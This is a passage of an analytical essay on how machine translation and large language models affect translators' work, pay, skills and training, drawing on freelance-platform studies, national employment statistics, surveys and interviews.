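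The way they measured earnings adds more uncertainty. In the full sample, translators took on a translation job in only 19% of months and earned nothing from translation in the rest. The researchers analysed the logarithm of earnings, a common way to study percentage changes, but zero has no logarithm, so an analyst must first add a small amount to every figure. The choice of amount affects the result. A fall from $100 to nothing is 4.6 on the logarithmic scale if the analyst adds a dollar, and 9.2 with a cent. The loss is probably real, because the share of jobs that were translation also fell, by 5.7 percentage points, and calculating that share doesn't involve logarithms.

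The comparison group also seems odd. Qiao and colleagues applied the same method to eleven other kinds of work and found that photographers' earnings rose by 177% compared with those of construction designers. ChatGPT is very unlikely to have caused such a large rise. Either the logarithms exaggerate the changes, or construction designers had a bad year for reasons unrelated to AI. If they had a bad year, the study understates translators' losses, because it compares translators with people who were also losing work.

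The sums were small. Translators in the full sample averaged $112 a month from translation on the platform, so a 29.7% fall comes to about $33. Most must have had other income, and about a third of the jobs they accepted there weren't translation. The study counts only translation, so a translator who switched to other work may have lost much less overall.

Experienced translators seemed more likely than newer ones to stop taking jobs. If they are also more skilled, this is what we would expect from Akerlof's argument that good sellers leave the market. But experienced translators may also have had better clients elsewhere.

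### When AI stops helping freelancers

Web developers on the same platform earned 66.5% more after ChatGPT's release than the comparison predicted. To explain why web developers gained and translators lost, Qiao and colleagues built a model in which AI does part of the freelancer's work, making each job cheaper to complete, but also lets some clients manage without a freelancer.

In the model, *n* freelancers offer the same service. AI can do a share *a* of the tasks, so the cost of a job falls from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*. The most that any client would pay, *S*(*a*), falls as AI improves, and the price drops by *b* for each extra job on offer. Each freelancer then does this much work:

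[*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*] ÷ [*b*(*n* + 1)]

As *a*, the share of tasks AI can do, rises, work increases as long as costs fall faster than what clients will pay. The "inflection point" is where the two fall at the same rate. In an invented example, *c* is 10 and *S*(*a*) is 20 − 15*a*². Compared with having no AI, each freelancer has 17% more work when AI can do a third of the tasks, 16% less when it can do 80% of them, and 50% less when it can do them all.

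Translators lost work after ChatGPT's release and seem to have lost a little more after GPT-4 arrived in March 2023. This fits the model but supports it only weakly, because the second loss was small enough to be partly chance. The model also assumes that better AI always drives clients away, and at an increasing rate, so its prediction that a decline will continue comes largely from that assumption. It does not allow for the possibility that cheap translation brings in new clients who later need a professional.

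### Other evidence from freelance platforms

Comparing translators with other translators avoids the problem with construction designers. Google introduced its neural system in stages, so for a while some language pairs had it and others didn't. *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution* uses this staged rollout and the later release of ChatGPT to study demand on a major platform in 2016–2017 and 2022–2023. Google's system reduced demand for ordinary translation but had no detectable effect on demand for transcreation, or freer rewriting. ChatGPT reduced demand for both, and by considerably more than Google's system had.

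*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and employment, gives figures for the first effect. It reports that what seems to be an earlier version of the study, by Yilmaz and colleagues, found 13% to 20% fewer transactions for ordinary translation. Translators' earnings fell but prices hardly changed, so the loss came more from fewer jobs than from lower pay per job.

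In 2016, clients mostly stopped paying people for the texts that machines handled best, as one would expect if they were choosing sensibly. The later fall in transcreation is harder to interpret, because language models are better at creative rewriting than Google's system was, but clients could also easily overrate them.

The review also covers three studies of several kinds of work on freelance platforms. Of these, writing is the closest to translation, and one study groups the two together. Hui and colleagues followed individual freelancers, Demirci and colleagues counted job advertisements, and Teutloff and colleagues compared about 3 million advertisements with the number they expected from earlier trends.

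| Study | Type of work | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Yilmaz and colleagues | Ordinary translation, after Google's neural system | 13–20% fewer transactions |
| Qiao and colleagues | Translation, after ChatGPT | 9% fewer jobs, 30% lower earnings |
| Hui and colleagues | Writing services, after ChatGPT | 2% fewer jobs, 5% lower earnings |
| Demirci and colleagues | Writing, after ChatGPT | 30% fewer advertisements |
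| Teutloff and colleagues | Writing, translation and similar skills, after ChatGPT | 20–50% fewer advertisements |

All five point the same way, but they measure different things. If advertisements fall by 30% and 30% of freelancers leave, those who stay have as much work as before. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that in the kinds of work most exposed to ChatGPT, demand fell by more than the number of freelancers, so each job attracted more bids. Some freelancers moved into programming, which paid better and which ChatGPT had made easier to learn. Those with the best ratings were the most likely to move, and they gained from it.

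The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) cites an Oxford Internet Institute index showing that new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release. This is a before-and-after comparison, so it would also include the effect of any general slump in online work after the pandemic. A slump can't be the whole explanation, though, because total demand was still growing on the platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied.

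Platforms are a small and unusual part of the translation market. Clients use them for short jobs, often with translators they have never hired before. A translator who has worked for the same drug company for ten years probably doesn't need them. Brookings, an American research institute, explains that researchers study platforms because ordinary employment adjusts slowly and may not show early effects of AI. For the same reason, losses on platforms are probably larger than in the rest of the market, at least at first. Among Danish employees in general, the review reports effects of less than 1%.

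### American employment and pay

The US government counts translators and interpreters together. The latest figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, and the older ones come from Slator's reports on the bureau's data. The pay figures cover only employees.

| | 2016 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 68,200 | 78,300 | 73,900 |
| Share self-employed | – | 32% | 28% |
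| Median pay | $46,120 | $57,090 | $60,170 |
| Median pay, all occupations | $37,040 | – | $50,980 |

Jobs fell by 4,400, or about 6%, between 2023 and 2025. Almost all of the fall seems to have been among the self-employed, who went from about 25,000 to 20,700, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,200. This fits the idea that freelancers lose work first, but the split is calculated from rounded percentages, and two years are too few to establish a trend.

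Pay for salaried translators and interpreters in the United States rose by 30% between 2016 and 2025, compared with 38% for all occupations. They still earn more than the typical American worker, but their advantage has shrunk from 25% to 18%.

The bureau once expected 80,300 jobs by 2026, but now expects only 75,400 by 2035. That would be growth of 2% in ten years, compared with 3% for all occupations. The bureau still predicts about 6,000 openings a year, but most would be to replace people who retire or change occupation.

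Even this modest growth may not include written translation. The bureau expects video calls to create more work for sign language interpreters, and interpreters also work in schools, hospitals and courts, so the total could rise while the number of translators falls. The bureau also argues that computers can't yet match human translators in most cases. That is hard to reconcile with the latest WMT results, in which professionals and other raters often judged the best machine translation to be as good as the human one or better.

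The Financial Times gives a more pessimistic account, based on American data on employees. It finds that translators and interpreters' share of all employment is almost 20% below its peak, after a marked fall in their number over the past five years. Their share also falls when other occupations grow. For example, if the number of translators fell by 10% while total employment rose by 10%, their share would fall by 18%.

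The newspaper also finds that, for the first time, typical pay is consistently below the average for the whole economy. This seems to contradict the bureau, but they may use different averages. The bureau compares medians, the pay of the person in the middle. A mean for the whole economy would be higher, because a few very large salaries pull it up. Both sources show that translators' pay has lost ground.

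Sources also disagree about job growth before ChatGPT. In the Financial Times's data, growth in the number of translators and interpreters became very slow around 2010, when Google Translate became popular. But Michigan Public (2024), an American radio network, cites bureau figures showing that jobs grew by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018. Michigan Public's figure probably includes the self-employed, which would explain some of the difference if many of the new translators were freelancers. Rapid growth doesn't disprove the estimate by Frey and Llanos-Paredes, because jobs might have grown even faster without machine translation. But it means that the release of the Google Translate app isn't an obvious turning point.

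The pandemic also makes recent changes harder to understand. It stopped much face-to-face interpreting and moved some of it online, and the official count doesn't distinguish these effects from changes in written translation.

### Government translators in Canada

Canada's Translation Bureau, the main employer of the country's translators, has announced that it will cut its workforce by 25% by 2030. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, cite this as one reason to worry about the profession's future. The cut is still a plan, and a government that wanted to save money might have planned it even without AI.

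Even with a quarter fewer staff, the amount of human translation could also fall by less than a quarter. The federal government must publish in both English and French, so the amount of text to translate is unlikely to shrink by that much. The bureau could have machines translate more of it, ask the remaining staff to correct machine drafts, or send more to outside contractors. If it used more contractors, some of the jobs would move to freelancers, probably with less security. Not all public employers are taking the same approach, and European Union institutions were still recruiting staff translators in the autumn of 2026.

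### Output and employment in China

China's translation industry shrank in 2025, according to the *2026 China Translation Industry Development Report*. The news site Huanqiu put the industry's output that year at 70.12 billion yuan. But Peng Tianyang, the dean of a translation school in Beijing, warned against reading too much into the fall, because the statistics leave out translation sold by technology companies. Many such companies have started offering AI translation, Peng says in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026), an article in the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily.

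If clients have moved from translation agencies to technology companies, the whole market may be growing, but this is limited reassurance for translators because the omitted spending mostly pays for software.

The same report counts 6.867 million people working in translation, 0.9% more than a year earlier. The total must include many people who translate occasionally or as part of another job, because dividing the industry's output among them gives each about 10,200 yuan (roughly $1,400) a year, before agencies take a share. It could therefore easily rise while full-time translators lose work.

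Companies deliver nearly 30% of translation jobs using machines alone, and have people correct machine drafts in about another 40%. People translate the remaining 30% or so in other ways. There is still demand for human work, as 60% of buyers named written translation as one of their main needs, compared with 52% who wanted AI translation.

### Surveys of lost work

In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union that includes literary translators, surveyed its members about generative AI. Of the translators who replied, 36% said they had already lost work because of it, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. More than three-quarters expected it to hurt their future income, which Frey cites as a sign of wider anxiety.

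The survey had 787 respondents, but these included writers and illustrators, so the percentages for translators rest on a smaller group. If 100 of them were translators, for example, the true figure could easily be 27% or 45% rather than 36%, even if the union had picked them at random. Instead, members chose whether to reply, and those who had lost work had more reason to do so. The question also asked translators to name the cause, which they often can't know.

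Respondents to the 2025 and 2026 rounds of ELIS Research's European survey also reported falling volumes of work, according to Bowker and Rodrigues. The two heard the same from translators in Quebec after writing to all 2,750 or so members of the province's professional association in November 2025. Lost work was common among the 307 who answered the questions about clients, although some weren't sure whether they had lost any.

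They also asked whether clients had come back after a bad experience with AI. Such returns would be good evidence that buyers had been wrong to drop translators and later realized it. The answers were mixed, and many translators didn't know. A client who never returns may be satisfied with the machine, or may not yet have noticed the problems in its translations.

Of 197 Quebec translators surveyed through their professional association, 58 (29.4%) said they were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, 52.8% said they weren't and 17.8% were undecided. Those 58 make up 2% of the association's members, so the true share could be far lower than 29% if the members who didn't reply are content. It could also be higher, since the most discouraged translators may have ignored the survey, and those who had already left the association never received it. The survey took about 40 minutes,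 and only 175 people finished it.

Other surveys give lower figures, but their questions were different. In a 2025 British survey, 66% of translators expected to stay in the profession for at least five more years. In a French survey from 2022, 9% were considering a change of career and another 15% planned to make translation a smaller part of their work. The French survey was done before most translators had heard of ChatGPT, so the difference between 9% and 29% may partly reflect what has happened since. Translators who think about leaving also may not do so.

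When asked how they felt about AI in their profession, 44% of translators in Quebec had mixed feelings, over a quarter were positive and just over a fifth were negative. Most work from English into French, which machines translate relatively well, so they have good reason to feel threatened.

Surveys can't establish how much work AI has taken, but they are useful because they include translators who work for agencies and regular clients, whom the platform studies miss. Those translators also report losing work.

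### More translation, less paid work

The amount of text that the world translates has grown enormously, but a translator's income depends only on the part that someone pays a person to work on. Suppose companies in a country used to have 100 million words a year translated, all by people at €0.10 a word. Translators earned €10 million between them. AI then makes translation so cheap that the companies order 150 million words. If they divide the work roughly as in China, and pay post-editors 40% less, as agencies in Belgium do, the result is:

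| | Words | Rate | Translators' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine only | 45 million | – | €0 |
| Post-editing | 60 million | €0.06 | €3.6 million |
| Human translation | 45 million | €0.10 | €4.5 million |
| Total | 150 million | | €8.1 million |

Translators now work on 105 million words, slightly more than before, but earn 19% less in total. The volume would have to grow by 85% for them to earn as much as they used to. If post-editing is 66% faster than translating, those who still have work earn about the same per hour, and the loss comes almost entirely from fewer paid hours, so a survey of hourly pay would not show it.

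The industry's revenue is also a poor guide to translators' income, because agencies keep part of it. Suppose a client used to pay an agency €0.18 a word, and the agency paid the translator €0.10. The client now pays €0.14 and the translator gets €0.06, so the agency still keeps €0.08. If the volume grows by 30%, the agency's revenue rises by 1% while its translators' income falls by 22%.

Frey notes that the American translation industry's revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, or by about 10%. Consumer prices rose by about 18% over the same period, so unless those figures are already adjusted for inflation, the industry shrank in real terms.

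Large agencies are also earning more from other services. TransPerfect, one of the largest, increased its revenue by 7% in 2025 to $1.32 billion, but traditional language services made up less than half of the total for the first time. Revenue from those services must therefore have grown by less than 7%, and may have fallen.

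## What happens to skill and professional standing

Translators can lose work and income without their work becoming easier. The Financial Times titled its 2026 article on translators' jobs and pay "How AI has de-skilled translation", but "de-skilled" can refer to three different changes.

The machine's draft of the pump manual might be so good that anyone who writes clear English could finish it, in which case the job needs less skill than before. Alternatively, the post-editor might still have to know German, pumps and drug doses to notice that the word "milligrams" is wrong, while the agency pays for the job as if it were proofreading. A third possibility is that the agency still has a linguist who can find such mistakes, but that linguist is about to retire and no younger translator has learned to do it.

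### Easier tasks and harder tasks

Automation can raise or lower the skill a job needs, depending on which tasks it removes. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) treats an occupation as a set of tasks that every worker in it must be able to do. When software takes over the easier tasks, workers spend more time on the hard ones, so fewer people qualify and wages rise. When it takes over the hardest tasks, more people can do the rest, so more enter the occupation and wages fall. The paper's main example is two kinds of American clerk between 1980 and 2018.

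| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers took over | Mostly easier ones, such as basic bookkeeping | Mostly harder ones, such as working out prices |
| Tasks that remained | Solving problems in the accounts | Counting and stocking |
| Hourly wage, after inflation | +39% | −13% |
| Number of jobs | −32% | +175% |

The pattern held across 303 occupations. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, a less technical account, Autor and Thompson (2026) report that wages rose by 18% when a job's required expertise increased by one standard deviation (roughly, a typical difference between occupations). They counted a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to a field. This measure might underrate translation, because "Translates documents from German into English" contains only everyday words, though few people can do the work.

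Autor and Thompson illustrate their argument with clerks, programmers and doctors, so applying it to translators is an inference. Translators resemble the inventory clerks in one way, because machines now write the draft, which used to be the core of the job. But somebody still has to compare the draft with the German original, and the ISO standard requires more experience from the reviser who does this than from the translator.

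Suppose drafting the manual takes a skill of 7 out of 10, comparing it with the German takes 8, and polishing the English takes 4. If a machine writes the draft and a person does the rest, the job still needs an 8. If the buyer also skips the comparison, the job needs only a 4, and far more people can do it. The buyer therefore helps decide whether post-editing is skilled work, and a buyer who can't see the errors that the comparison catches has little reason to pay for it.

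American pay and employment figures don't settle whether machines have lowered the skill translators need. Pay and employment for translators and interpreters have both fallen relative to other occupations. A change in required skill alone should move pay and employment in opposite directions, so a fall in demand fits the figures better. Autor and Thompson found that occupations that lost tasks also tended to lose jobs, an effect separate from that of expertise. Machines may still have lowered the skill required, if more jobs disappeared than newcomers took up.

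The effect can also differ between people in the same occupation. Autor and Thompson note that writing basic code is a chore for a senior programmer but the main thing a junior one has to offer. Similarly, an experienced medical translator might be glad to leave the manual's pages on recycling the packaging to AI and spend the time on the doses, but a beginner whom the agency would have trusted only with the recycling pages would be left without work.

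This loss of skill can also reverse. At Amazon, software first replaced most of the thinking in warehouse jobs, which made them less skilled. Robots are now replacing the physical work, so the remaining jobs could become scarcer, more technical and better paid. Something similar could happen to translators if LLMs become able to do routine checking reliably. Translators would then settle the passages that are hardest for the machines, but this work would probably employ fewer people.

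### As much skill, less reward

Translators mostly say that their work takes as much skill as ever. Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed 19 translators, and seven described reading a whole text before translating any of it, to learn its terms and tone. One said that students tend to pick the first meaning in the dictionary, which can be wrong for the period or the kind of text. A legal translator compared drafting with AI to boiling something on the stove, saying "you can't turn your back to it," because the translator is still responsible for the result.

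Tests of error detection partly support these translators' claim that their work is difficult, which they have an interest in making. In the later study by Popov and colleagues, a professional found more of the serious errors than inexperienced assessors did. Three LLMs combined found even more, so professionals may not keep their advantage in this part of the job.

One interviewee said LLMs appealed to their company because the output was at least consistent. The company sent much of its translation to agencies, whose work was sometimes really good and sometimes really bad, and it couldn't ask for the same good freelancer again. The company could tell good work from bad, but good freelancers couldn't benefit from this because it hired them through agencies.

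The way companies organise post-editing can also stop translators from using skills the text still needs. Chechelnitsky and colleagues compare this kind of post-editing to sewing a single seam instead of making the whole garment. Moorkens and colleagues describe online platforms that break texts into fragments, leaving translators with repetitive work and little sense of responsibility for the result. If five people each correct 20 segments of the pump manual, they may all miss that it says "line" on one page and "tube" on another.

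Even so, most translators in a larger interview study said AI had hardly changed how they saw their profession. For *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators’ Roles and Identities?*, Mao and Zheng (2025) interviewed 41 translators in spring 2025, all but two of them Chinese. Twenty-six reported little change, ten felt that AI had eroded their professional identity, and five wanted to redefine that identity around skill with AI.

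Respondents had fared worse in the market than these answers suggest. Of the 41, 21 reported falling rates, tighter deadlines and less work. One client asked a translator to disclose any use of AI, then cut the fee. A state-owned company gave its translators secretarial duties. Someone attributed a game translator's own creative work to AI. But academic clients increasingly valued linguists who could correct AI's mistakes.

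Fifteen of the 41 translators interviewed worried about being marginalised, partly because AI helps unqualified people compete with them. This could mean that the job now needs less skill, or that unqualified competitors do it worse but win clients who can't tell the difference. Interviews with translators can't show which explanation is right.

Long before ChatGPT, translators complained that clients undervalued them. *Automation anxiety and translators* (Vieira, 2018) analysed translators' blog and forum posts, 90% of which dated from 2010 or later, according to a summary by the language company cApStAn. Translators who complained about pay mostly blamed business practices, and machine translation was a secondary issue. They criticised machine translation mostly for its limitations and for how companies used it, and less from fear that it would outperform them. But the systems of the time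 were much worse than today's, and freelancers who feared this might not have said so where clients could read it.

More recent accounts are bleaker. In 2025 the American journalist Brian Merchant published translators' stories under the title *AI Killed My Job: Translators*. Chechelnitsky and colleagues summarised these and a similar collection. They say the translators disagreed about AI as a technology but tended to see it as a means of devaluing their work. Some could no longer afford to stay in the profession. A title like Merchant's attracts people who have lost work, so the stories can't show how common their experience is.

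### Who welcomes the tools

Translators seem to like AI best when they decide for themselves how to use it. The translators Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed mostly used LLMs to look things up and seldom to translate whole texts. One who worked with Sanskrit and other old Indian languages found LLMs better than dictionaries. Another, who translated text for apps, asked them for shorter versions that would fit on the screen. Complaints came from translators whose employers were pressing them to work faster, but also from some who already had a method that suited them.

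Mao and Zheng found a similar range of uses among the 268 translators who answered their survey. About two-thirds valued AI as a source of ideas when they were stuck. In the interviews, beginners particularly appreciated it for learning, while experienced translators used it to refine their wording and extend their knowledge.

Beginners were also more likely to feel diminished by AI. Asked to describe their role since adopting it, some translators chose phrases such as "translators with wings" or "an entire team rolled into one". Beginners more often called themselves "brick carriers", "scapegoats" or "word babysitters".

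Translators who rated themselves as more skilled with AI were somewhat less likely to say that it had made them dissatisfied with their jobs (a correlation of −0.25). Mao and Zheng conclude that translators need to improve their AI skills. That may be good advice, but the survey only weakly supports it, because people who already enjoy using AI probably learn more about it. The researchers also excluded 84 translators who didn't use AI, some of whom objected to it on ethical grounds.

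Learning to use AI seems even less likely to restore translators' standing with other people. Mao and Zheng's model, which included how translators used AI and how skilled they were with it, explained 8.5% of the variation in job dissatisfaction but only 1.6% of the variation in perceived loss of status. The interviews suggest that status depends more on clients' attitudes. Only about a fifth of the translators had tried to teach the public what AI can't do.

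### Translators' own work as training data

Some translators also object to how companies built these systems. Translation systems learn most directly from sentence pairs like those in a translation memory. Yamada (2026), in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, describes how these pairs reach developers. Translators usually sign their rights over to an agency or its client. Some large agencies use their collected memories to train their own systems, or sell the data. Technology companies also gather translated documents and subtitles from the web without a contract with the translators.

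Post-editing adds to the supply of training data. When a post-editor changes "milligrams" to "micrograms", the agency gets a record of both the machine's error and the correction, which is excellent for training. The translator's fee rarely reflects the value of this data.

Translators' contribution to LLMs is hard to estimate. Researchers developed the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs, for machine translation, and tested it on translated text in 2017. LLMs learn mainly from ordinary text, as Yamada acknowledges, but fairly small amounts of good translated text can improve a model's command of several languages. Translators may therefore have contributed more than their share of the data suggests.

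Copyright gives translators little help. It protects the wording of a translation but not the translator's habits in choosing terms or resolving ambiguities, which are much of what clients pay for and what a model can learn. Translators who have signed away their rights usually can't sue even over the wording.

The rules on training AI on copyrighted works also differ between countries. Japan broadly allows companies to analyse these works by computer and gives copyright owners no right to opt out. In the European Union, copyright owners can forbid commercial use of this kind, and developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. American courts decide case by case. In June 2025 two judges found that training LLMs on books was fair use, though both rulings had limits. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld a decision against a company that had trained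 a legal research tool on a competitor's summaries.

Yamada wants contracts to require translators' consent and payment before anyone trains AI on their work. A collecting society, like those that distribute royalties to musicians, could negotiate for them. Yamada also argues that translators' bargaining position is improving, because models that learn from AI-generated text get worse and the web is filling up with it. This may be too optimistic, because machine-made reference translations already work about as well as human ones, at least for ranking translation systems.

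Such payments might also be small. At a hypothetical fee of a tenth of a cent per word, a translator with 5 million words in translation memories would receive €5,000, far less than a lost career is worth. But the complaint is about fairness as well as money, and it doesn't depend on buyers misjudging quality, because translators would have at least as strong a claim if their work had made machine translation perfect.

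### How beginners become experts

Translators have traditionally learned on texts where mistakes matter little, but these are also the texts that buyers can most sensibly give to a machine. When the distributor uses an LLM to translate its list of spare parts, it removes a job on which a beginner could have practised before moving on to the manual.

Chinese translators interviewed by Huxiu describe falling pay and fewer orders, for which AI is only partly responsible. When Anna went freelance around 2012, beginners earned only ¥70 to ¥90 per 1,000 characters for written work, but both written work and interpreting were plentiful, and she made more than ¥200,000 in her first year. Some cheap jobs now pay less than half those rates, even before adjusting for inflation, and several online groups that shared work among part-time translators have shut down for lack of orders. Newcomers need experience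 to get work, but they can only gain it by working.

Opinions differ on whether AI can help beginners learn. Several translators interviewed by Chechelnitsky and colleagues advised translators not to use it until they have developed the necessary judgement. The beginners in Mao and Zheng's study valued it as a learning aid. Autor and Thompson cite research in which AI tools helped new customer service agents learn their jobs faster. None of these studies measured whether people who learn by post-editing become good translators. A fair test would be to train one group mainly on post-editing and another mainly on translating from scratch, then give both groups a machine draft with planted mistakes.

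Autor and Thompson expect other forms of training to replace lost entry-level work, as medical residencies and flight simulators do, provided that experts are valuable enough to justify the cost. A translation simulator would be cheap to build, since it needs little more than texts with known mistakes. Paying somebody to learn for several years is harder, because an agency that trains a freelancer may lose them to a competitor, and clients who can't see the difference in quality won't pay extra for it.

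The best-known recent setback to university training for translators was in Monterey, California. In August 2025, Middlebury College in Vermont announced that it would end the in-person graduate programmes at its institute there by June 2027. They included degrees in translation, interpreting and localisation, according to Slator's *Middlebury University to Phase Out Graduate Programs in Monterey*. Southern Metropolis Daily reports that the institute was known as the "Harvard of translation" and that many people considered AI the main reason for its closure.

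Middlebury's president, Baucom, called the closure a financial decision in *Middlebury to conclude graduate programs in Monterey, California*, and did not mention AI. Enrolment had fluctuated for 15 years and then dropped steeply after the pandemic, in line with a national trend for in-person graduate programmes. Monterey County Now reported that Monterey accounted for $8.7 million of Middlebury's $14.1 million deficit. The institute also taught subjects such as international policy and nuclear non-proliferation, where machine translation is unlikely to have kept students away. AI may have discouraged some people from applying for the translation degrees, but Baucom did not give enrolment by subject.

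Some of the degrees will also survive. In August 2026 Soka University of America (2026), a private university in California, announced that it was taking over the campus. Middlebury says eight in-person and three online programmes will continue. The programmes listed in Soka's *Apply to the Monterey Institute* include translation and localisation management, translation and interpreting between Chinese and English, and two degrees in interpreting alone. None is in translation alone, so people who want to specialise in written work will have less choice.

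A shortage of experts would take years to appear. Suppose a country has 1,000 expert revisers who each work for 25 years, so 40 retire each year and 40 newly trained ones replace them. Training takes five years. If the number of people starting training halves today, the number of experts stays the same for five years, because those already in training continue to qualify. After ten years there are still 900 experts, and the number falls to 500 only in the long run. Buyers could therefore find good revisers easily for a decade while the profession was failing to replace them. The shortage would matter less if machines had meanwhile halved the need for revisers.

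### Specialists and new roles

Moorkens and colleagues see the market splitting, with cheap translation under threat while expensive work still needs very good translators. Two of the most experienced people interviewed by Chechelnitsky and colleagues could turn down work that didn't meet their standards, partly to protect their reputations.

Huxiu's translators include some successes of this kind. Pan Ting, the patent translator, now has some direct clients and says the texts they send often contain mistakes that a person has to notice. Anna's company concentrates on medicine, and its revenue has been stable since 2023, though below its peak. Xia Tian moved into a compliance job at a drug company and earns ¥110,000 to ¥160,000 a year from translating on the side. But none of the three depends on freelance written translation for a living. Anna's company has largely given up ordinary written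 work, and Pan Ting and Xia Tian both translate as a sideline.

Translators' fears may also exceed their actual losses. None of Mao and Zheng's interviewees who felt that AI had eroded their identity reported an immediate threat to their job, and the number of salaried translators and interpreters in the United States has held steady since 2023. But interviews with working translators miss those who have already left the profession, and the salaried figures exclude freelancers.

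Some translators are moving into new roles. Moorkens and colleagues describe technology-related employment in the language industry as quite healthy. Peng Tianyang, the dean of a translation school in Beijing, told Southern Metropolis Daily that clients increasingly want a combined service that includes content writing, localisation and building collections of translated text. Peng's school has arranged student placements at a copyright company to train people who understand publishing and copyright as well as translation.

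These openings won't necessarily go to the translators who are losing work. Autor and Thompson observe that new kinds of expertise usually benefit people other than those whose skills have lost value, just as few displaced factory workers became programmers. A 55-year-old patent translator may not want to manage software, and a company may prefer to hire an engineer.

The new roles may also be few. A game localisation manager interviewed by Mao and Zheng had built a system in which AI drafts, reviews and revises every translation according to the company's rules. Building such a system is a more technical job than translating, and perhaps a better one, but the system does work that a company would once have hired a translator and a reviser to do.
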